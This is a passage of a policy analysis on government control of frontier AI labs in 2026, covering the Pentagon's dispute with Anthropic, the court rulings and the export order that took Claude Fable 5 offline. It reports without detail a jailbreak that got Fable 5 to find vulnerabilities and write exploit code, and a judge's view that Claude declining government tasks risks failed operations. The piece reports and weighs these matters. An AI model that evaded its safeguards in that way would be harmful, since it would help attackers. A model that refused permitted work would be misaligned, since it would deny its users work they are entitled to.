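- Visibility. The government requires labs to report incidents, disclose large computing clusters, submit models for evaluation and meet security standards.
- Conditional permission. Officials gain access to important training runs and a say over dangerous biological and hacking capabilities. They can hold back some deployments, limit who may use a model, and restrict the release of model weights (the files that contain a trained model).
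- Operational integration. Labs develop some models in secret, military and intelligence agencies come to depend on them, and the government directs part of their capacity. In return the labs get priority access to hardware and power.

According to the article, voluntary testing at CAISI was already providing visibility. The subject was evidently delicate, because the Commerce Department published a web page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the tests and soon took it down. The author regards the Fable 5 dispute as the first real test of the emerging system and expects it to strengthen the case for a formal review process.

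The three stages don't match the order of events very well. Anthropic's engineers were already at the NSA, which belongs under operational integration, while the executive order of June 2026 still rejected licensing and left early access voluntary. The military can evidently become deeply involved with a lab before the government has any settled power over what the lab releases. According to the article, soft nationalization may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, which seems to describe 2026 better than three orderly stages do.

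Four kinds of event could push Washington toward the third stage or beyond it.

1. A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example by finding unknown software vulnerabilities, making biological engineering much easier, or pursuing long research projects by itself. The danger of state intervention is greater if the lab admits that general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos.
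2. The government loses visibility, because it learns of a training run or a jump in capability too late or can't evaluate it independently.
3. The military comes to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or strategic warning, and demands guaranteed access and the right to override the lab.
4. A geopolitical shock exposes a threat to the American lead, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole in the control of computing power abroad, or proof that a rival has combined frontier models with its weapons or intelligence systems.

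A model's capabilities determine whether it crosses a dangerous threshold, but the lab decides how to announce them, and the article treats that decision as very important.

The article treats most lab leaders more gently than it treats Amodei. It says that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton have all spoken of catastrophe to emphasize the need for governance. Amodei also ties the danger to competition with China. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals, and *The Adolescence of Technology* warns that models could make it easier to design pathogens. The article concludes that all these statements strengthen the case for exceptional state authority over the labs.

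This argument is logically persuasive, since few people would leave the release of AI to a company's product team if it really resembles a weapon of mass destruction. But the historical case is incomplete, because the article names no official who changed his mind after hearing a lab leader's warning. The comparison with nuclear weapons can also support alternatives to national control. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has used it to suggest an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

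The author doesn't think a formal takeover is close, partly because the labs are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. The more likely result is an arrangement like the defense industry's, in which companies stay private but hold security clearances, report to the government and give it priority in a crisis.

### Huang's objection and the arms race

Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. At Stanford in 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the analogy stupid. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own children, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". He added that people who start from that comparison can't finish the thought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.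 The Cairo Review takes this as a warning that the wrong analogy can become self-fulfilling by leading Washington and Beijing to treat ordinary computing as weaponry.

Huang wants to sell chips in China, so he has an obvious reason to dislike the comparison. He has also used similar language himself, comparing the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan (Kundu, *Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know if AI will eventually destroy humanity*). His objection is strongest for chips, which most buyers use for harmless things, and weaker for a model such as Mythos, whose developer withheld it because of what it could do to other people's software.

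The AI Now Institute criticizes the language of an arms race for nearly the opposite reason: it thinks the language has served the companies very well. By presenting their success as a national interest, American AI firms win support from their own government and from others that want to compete. They can also describe attempts to hold them accountable as harmful to the country. The institute thinks this leaves the companies too strategically important to fail. It traces the tactic to the mid-2010s and says firms have used it against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms.

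*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found the same framing in what the major AI companies told the government as it prepared the Action Plan. Anthropic wrote of significant implications for national security, and Amazon said open markets served the country's security as well as its economy. OpenAI's comments mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited the need to beat it as a reason to build data centers faster and relax copyright rules. The plan gave the industry much of what it wanted.

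If talk of national security leads to state control, the companies should have come under more control in 2025. They mostly faced less regulation, which counts against the hastening view. A defender of that view could reply that state control came later, once models such as Mythos had made the talk seem literally true. The AI Now Institute offers some support for that reply. It expected the Trump administration to want companies to act more in line with the state's interests, and it called the arms race a "double-edged sword" for chipmakers, which lost a huge market when the Biden administration restricted their exports.

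The restrictions also show that the language of a race can justify opposing policies. Biden's officials wanted to stay ahead of China, so they limited its access to American chips. Trump's adviser David Sacks had the same aim but argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware. The labs' use of this language therefore doesn't predict whether officials will respond with subsidies or with orders.

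### Would the state have noticed anyway?

The labs' talk may not have mattered much, because a government was always going to notice a technology this powerful. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion piece of July 2026, suggests that if the labs are right about superintelligence, its capabilities may lead Washington to insist on monopolizing them, for safety and geopolitical reasons. If so, the product would alarm officials however modestly the companies described it. Adam Thierer observes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. He opposes those calls, but if they come with every such revolution, the labs' dramatic language alone can't have caused them.

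Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of this kind in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because AI would decide the balance of power and no startup could be left to handle superintelligence. Transformer quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". On this reasoning, a lab's cooperation makes little difference, because the state would step in over AI's capabilities and China. His deadline hasn't passed, and Anthropic was still selling shares to private investors in November 2026.

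The history partly supports him, because officials saw AI as a security matter years before the warnings of 2025 and 2026. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defense circles noticed immediately. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, urged technology companies to work with the military. The Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

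But they had help from the industry. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which included many industry insiders, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. According to Transformer, the commission's report had a lasting influence on policy and on who got jobs in the administration. After ChatGPT, the idea that AGI was close and would give its first owner a lasting advantage spread through Washington. Aschenbrenner's essay was also widely read, so if the government does start a project, it will be hard to say whether he foresaw it or helped cause it.

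Nvidia's experience in November 2026 supports the view that the state pays attention regardless of what a company says. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for months that its chips weren't weapons. He resigned on 12 November after reports linked him to a former executive accused of passing information to Beijing. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump publicly urged the company to take him back, and that the board did so after hearing from senior US officials about whether he posed a risk to national security.

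So the labs' statements probably didn't create the government's interest, but they may have made it come sooner and directed it toward particular labs and capabilities. Officials learned from Anthropic's account of Mythos which model to worry about and why. Without it, they might have found out months later, perhaps after an attack, when they would have been less inclined to keep any arrangement with the labs voluntary.

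### What is known about persuasion

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether security language from AI companies makes officials or the public more willing to accept state control of the labs. The closest is a survey published in 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an arms race. A message quoting a National Security Council official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead of China barely changed opinions. Another, quoting Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war, reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. However, the survey asked about military investment and cooperation with China, not about who should control private labs.

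Recent polls measure public opinion but not its causes. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's talk of a race for dominance. Agreement with that message doesn't seem to make Americans accept exceptional measures. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In that poll, 45% opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, and 35% supported it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that most voters want stricter rules for AI, even if those rules might give China the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result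 from a poll that a coalition of creative organizations had commissioned.

Military uses don't seem to make people prefer national control either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries compared possible rules for AI. On average, they favored government authority over private authority and international rules over national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. Public ownership has meanwhile become popular for reasons that have little to do with security. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* links 69% support for one such plan to layoffs.

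Officials' views may matter more than the public's, since officials restricted Fable 5 without a vote. But research on officials mostly describes how they talk. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI and found a shared belief that American companies were doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. A senator who believes that has as much reason to protect the companies as to control them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared AI policy language in the United States, the European Union and China, and found that all three discuss safety and risk in similar terms but regulate very differently.

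In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". This is the most direct account of how an official reacted to a lab's warning.

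## OpenAI and Anthropic compared in the 2026 Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked two labs with comparable models for permission to use those models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government banned its products. OpenAI agreed within hours, with some qualifications. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether cooperation protects a lab, although the two companies also differed in other ways.

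### Similar starting points

Both labs turned to defense work in 2024. In January, OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its usage policy. In November, Anthropic arranged with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies, and in December OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on drone defenses. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave each lab, along with Google and xAI, an award worth up to $200 million.

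Until Anthropic refused the Pentagon in 2026, it had cooperated with it at least as closely as OpenAI had. The Pentagon had been using a dedicated model called Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance that had taken 18 months of vetting. It was also the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

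### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't considered when they wrote existing laws. From December to early March he exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

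On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to write an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

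The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in a military system and the other that it was too important to lose. The DPA threat, which Hegseth never carried out, is more relevant to nationalization because he was proposing to set the terms on which a private lab supplied its product. It was still much milder than the forced retraining that jhallard imagined. The two limits Hegseth wanted to remove were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

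Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

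Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the National Nuclear Security Administration ordered Anthropic to stop work.

That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified systems. It amended the agreement on 2 March after heavy criticism, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed and looked opportunistic. The Pentagon was also still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing that "we are very close here".

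### The two sets of terms

Anthropic's lawsuits put its terms on the public record. OpenAI published a summary and excerpts of its agreement, but not the whole contract.

| Subject | Anthropic's position in February 2026 | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | At first, only what existing law allows. After the amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies |
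| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The models may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Technical safeguards | None that Anthropic can operate once it has delivered the model | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud, with cleared employees involved |
| Intelligence agencies | May use Claude, including for analysis of foreign intelligence | After the amendment, Pentagon agencies such as the NSA may not use the models without a further change to the contract |

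The two companies' surveillance terms ended up fairly close. The word "intentional" makes OpenAI's version somewhat looser, since a system built to watch foreigners can also collect data on many Americans, but OpenAI's agreement is the stricter of the two on intelligence agencies.

The difference over weapons is larger. Anthropic's ban was to apply until Anthropic decided its models were good enough, whereas OpenAI's limit refers to rules the government writes. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by changing its own policy. But OpenAI's clause doesn't forbid a weapon from acting without human control if those rules permit it.

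OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It can run safeguards on its models while the military is using them, whereas Anthropic delivers a finished model and can't see the Pentagon's queries, change the model or switch it off. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was wrong and the layer works, OpenAI has more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic did, even though the Pentagon expelled Anthropic for fear of interruptions.

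The simplest explanation is that officials cared mostly about who decides doubtful cases. Michael complained that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Ben Thompson objected to Anthropic on much the same grounds. OpenAI's limits restrict the Pentagon too, but they rest largely on laws and policies that government lawyers interpret.

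### Judge Lin's ruling on the first designation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

The first law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. Congress was worried about covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. If being difficult made a supplier an adversary, the definition would no longer limit the secretary.

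By then the government had abandoned much of its technical case. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't do this to a model it had already delivered, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before using it. The government didn't dispute either point. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides for itself when to adopt a new version. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and other suppliers was that the government said it didn't trust Anthropic.

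Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps. There was no evidence in its files that anyone had considered less drastic measures, such as not renewing the contract. The official responsible for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with Anthropic, and he finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

Lin's most important finding for comparing the two labs was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violated the First Amendment. Anthropic had kept the same two limits throughout its two years of work with the government, and its government customers had praised the product. Nobody in the government had raised a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly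 hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. Lin also concluded that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because Michael kept negotiating after the designation. She thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had finished punishing Anthropic in public.

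Lin's ruling covered the designation, the president's ban on government use, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no law authorized the order to contractors. But Lin didn't require anyone to buy from Anthropic, and she left the Pentagon free to replace it by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the second

The other law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. On 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic posed such a risk.

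Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He didn't require a bad motive, because "manipulate" doesn't always imply one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

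Katsas also thought the danger was real enough. He described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). His evidence was that Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

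Lin had examined similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she considered happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The only evidence about a military operation was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

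The majority disagreed with Lin about motive too. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI safety. The Pentagon hadn't followed the law's procedures for notifying Anthropic in advance, but according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority called this a harmless error because following them wouldn't have changed the decision.

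Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as section 3252, so Hegseth had no authority to use it against Anthropic, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which supports her reading because those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously". But the list also includes "extract data", which needn't be malicious.

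Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The argument for the Pentagon doesn't really depend on the dictionary. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued after Lin's decision that the military can't plan around a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses of something military missions depend on. That is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to exclude the old supplier from other companies' military work, including work that involves neither surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons.

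### The position at the end of 2026

The two rulings are legally compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute she interpreted. The ban across the government, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation therefore all remained blocked. The second designation still let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. That designation had been in force since March, and the appeals court had refused in April to suspend it. In that decision, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

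Mondaq advised that, in practice, a contractor has to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models in federal work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive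 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December the second designation was still in force, but its legality was not settled.

### What refusing cost, and what agreeing cost

Anthropic forecast to Lin's court that the full set of measures, if they took full effect, would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters later reported that the company said the designation had already cost it billions. Some of the damage was real. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with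 the Food and Drug Administration.

Yet Anthropic's revenue rose very fast in the same year, and the government cited this as evidence that the measures had done little harm. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her preliminary order had suspended most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began.

The judge was right about the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, which might have ruined the company if Amazon or Google had obeyed it. But her order didn't cover the second designation, and Anthropic grew enormously while that designation was in force. Its Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, roughly 0.12% of the $81 billion a year it was taking in by late October. A lab of this size can evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but nobody knows whether it could afford to lose every company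 that sells to the Pentagon.

The agreement with the Pentagon hurt OpenAI mostly among its users and employees. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day after the announcement, while Claude went to the top of Apple's list of free apps. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement. Other OpenAI employees, along with some from Google, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A jump in uninstalls over one weekend is poor evidence of lasting distrust, but it suggests that refusing the Pentagon won Anthropic some customers and that its growth in 2026 was partly due to the dispute.

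OpenAI also gave up most of its say over how the military uses its models. Altman told employees in early March that operational decisions belonged to the government and that the company didn't get to choose which military actions it approved of. Anthropic's formal position was closer to this than the dispute suggests. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation, but he wanted two exceptions fixed in advance.

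### How well the dispute tests the two views

At first sight, the dispute fits the view that cooperating with the government helps a lab avoid nationalization. Anthropic faced a ban, two designations and a threat to use the Defense Production Act against it, while OpenAI got a contract for classified work.

The punishment wasn't a step toward nationalization. A government that wants control of a lab doesn't normally order its own agencies to stop using the lab's product. On the five-step scale from customer to owner, the state moved below customer. Only two of its measures would have given it more control over Anthropic. Using the DPA as threatened would have let the government dictate Anthropic's terms, and the order to contractors would have restricted whom Anthropic could sell to. Hegseth dropped the DPA threat, and Lin struck down the order.

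The presence of rivals probably explains a lot of this, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a lab that refused and had no substitute. The nearest evidence is Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using it within weeks, although the president had told all agencies never to deal with Anthropic again. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. They negotiated for Mythos and didn't seize it, but Anthropic was offering it, so this doesn't show how they would have responded to a refusal.

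It is also unclear what Anthropic was punished for. If the appeals court is right, the cause was its refusal of a contract term, and the comparison with OpenAI is reasonably clean. If Lin is right, the cause was public criticism, and a lab that refused quietly might have lost a contract and nothing more. Karp's advice would then need to change from giving soldiers whatever they ask for to not embarrassing the administration. Lin's evidence on timing is strong, and Michael's memo explicitly cites the company's behavior toward the press. But Anthropic was refusing the term and criticizing publicly at the same time, so it's hard to say what either would have led to alone.

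Signing on 27 February would probably have saved Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum offered the company an escape if it accepted the terms, and Michael was still trying to close a deal a week later. The government said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, but that isn't enough to support Lin's conclusion that Anthropic couldn't have escaped by agreeing.

The dispute also gives some support to the view that cooperation hastens nationalization. Hegseth's order of 9 January imposed the new clause through the contracts of every lab that sells to the Pentagon, so cooperative labs faced it because they were suppliers. But insisting on its own terms as a customer doesn't give the Pentagon control over what OpenAI builds or what it sells to anyone else. The six-month phase-out is better evidence, because the president couldn't have threatened a lab with criminal consequences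 for abandoning military systems it had never supplied.

Two companies are a very small sample, and these two weren't independent. OpenAI negotiated knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, which must have made refusing look worse. The Pentagon had just expelled a supplier and needed a new one, which may have won OpenAI better terms than it would have got in January. Lin thought the government had meant to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and contractors. If so, the punishment caused some of OpenAI's cooperation.

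Politics further weakens the comparison. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. Amodei told his staff that the company was out of favor partly because it supported regulation and hadn't supported Trump. The president called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in the post that banned it. A lab with better relations with the administration might have refused the same clause and lost only the contract, and a different administration might not have used a supply chain law.

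The appeals court's reading of section 4713 may be the most lasting result of the dispute. Every frontier lab trains its models to decline some requests, and OpenAI promises to run safeguards on the Pentagon's use. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, and motive doesn't matter, OpenAI's models fit the definition about as well as Claude does. The secretary would still have to show that excluding them was necessary for national security, but the majority was very deferential on that point. OpenAI's agreement keeps it on good terms with the Pentagon for now, but doesn't protect it from the power Hegseth used against Anthropic.

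## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive restricting foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been available to the public for three days, and by that night nobody could use it. The Pentagon dispute had been about the terms one customer could demand, but this order affected everyone who used Anthropic's best model. The order is therefore a better test of whether cooperation leaves a lab free to decide what it releases.

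### Mythos before the order

In April Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from general release, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It set up Project Glasswing so that selected organizations could use Mythos to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Twelve companies took part at the launch. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic then added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies.

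Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using Mythos too. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before. So one part of the department was using Anthropic's newest model while the government argued in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

It isn't clear what the NSA used Mythos for, but some of the work involved testing the government's own networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", according to KIRO 7. That is probably an overstatement, because a source told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which doesn't mean it could exploit them that fast, Capacity reported. The tests were authorized, and Warner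 mentioned them to argue for faster testing before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

Relations with the security agencies soured over who else had access. In the spring Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, that it wanted to add to Glasswing, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the new organizations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identified the company as SK Telecom, based on a Wired report. SK Telecom denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the carrier's access when the government asked. But according to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the episode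 damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the launch and that officials hadn't objected. The government had also helped to test Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

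Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to jailbreak Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House, which sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised it during a call about something else and told Bessent he was worried about every lab's models. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials, so Amazon wasn't the only source of alarm.

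Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Amodei then argued on a series of calls that the jailbreak was narrow, but officials, who had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA, weren't persuaded.

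Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person", including one inside the United States. It didn't order Anthropic to switch anything off. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions.

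Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m. Checking would have been hard even with more notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained that many companies build models into their own software, which passes on requests automatically. An American firm's coding tool could send Fable a foreign employee's question without Anthropic knowing who asked it.

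### The disputed flaw

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

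David Sacks, the president's adviser, described the flaw very differently, as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's account, in which the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export control as a last resort.

The public evidence mostly favors Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions people defending software normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Officials could still reasonably worry that a jailbreak might unlock more than Fable itself, since breaking all of its safeguards would expose Mythos, whereas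 breaking GPT-5.5's exposes only GPT-5.5. Anthropic says this technique came nowhere near doing that to Fable. The NSA may have had grounds to disagree, but none of these accounts describes its reasoning.

### How export law reaches a user in San Francisco

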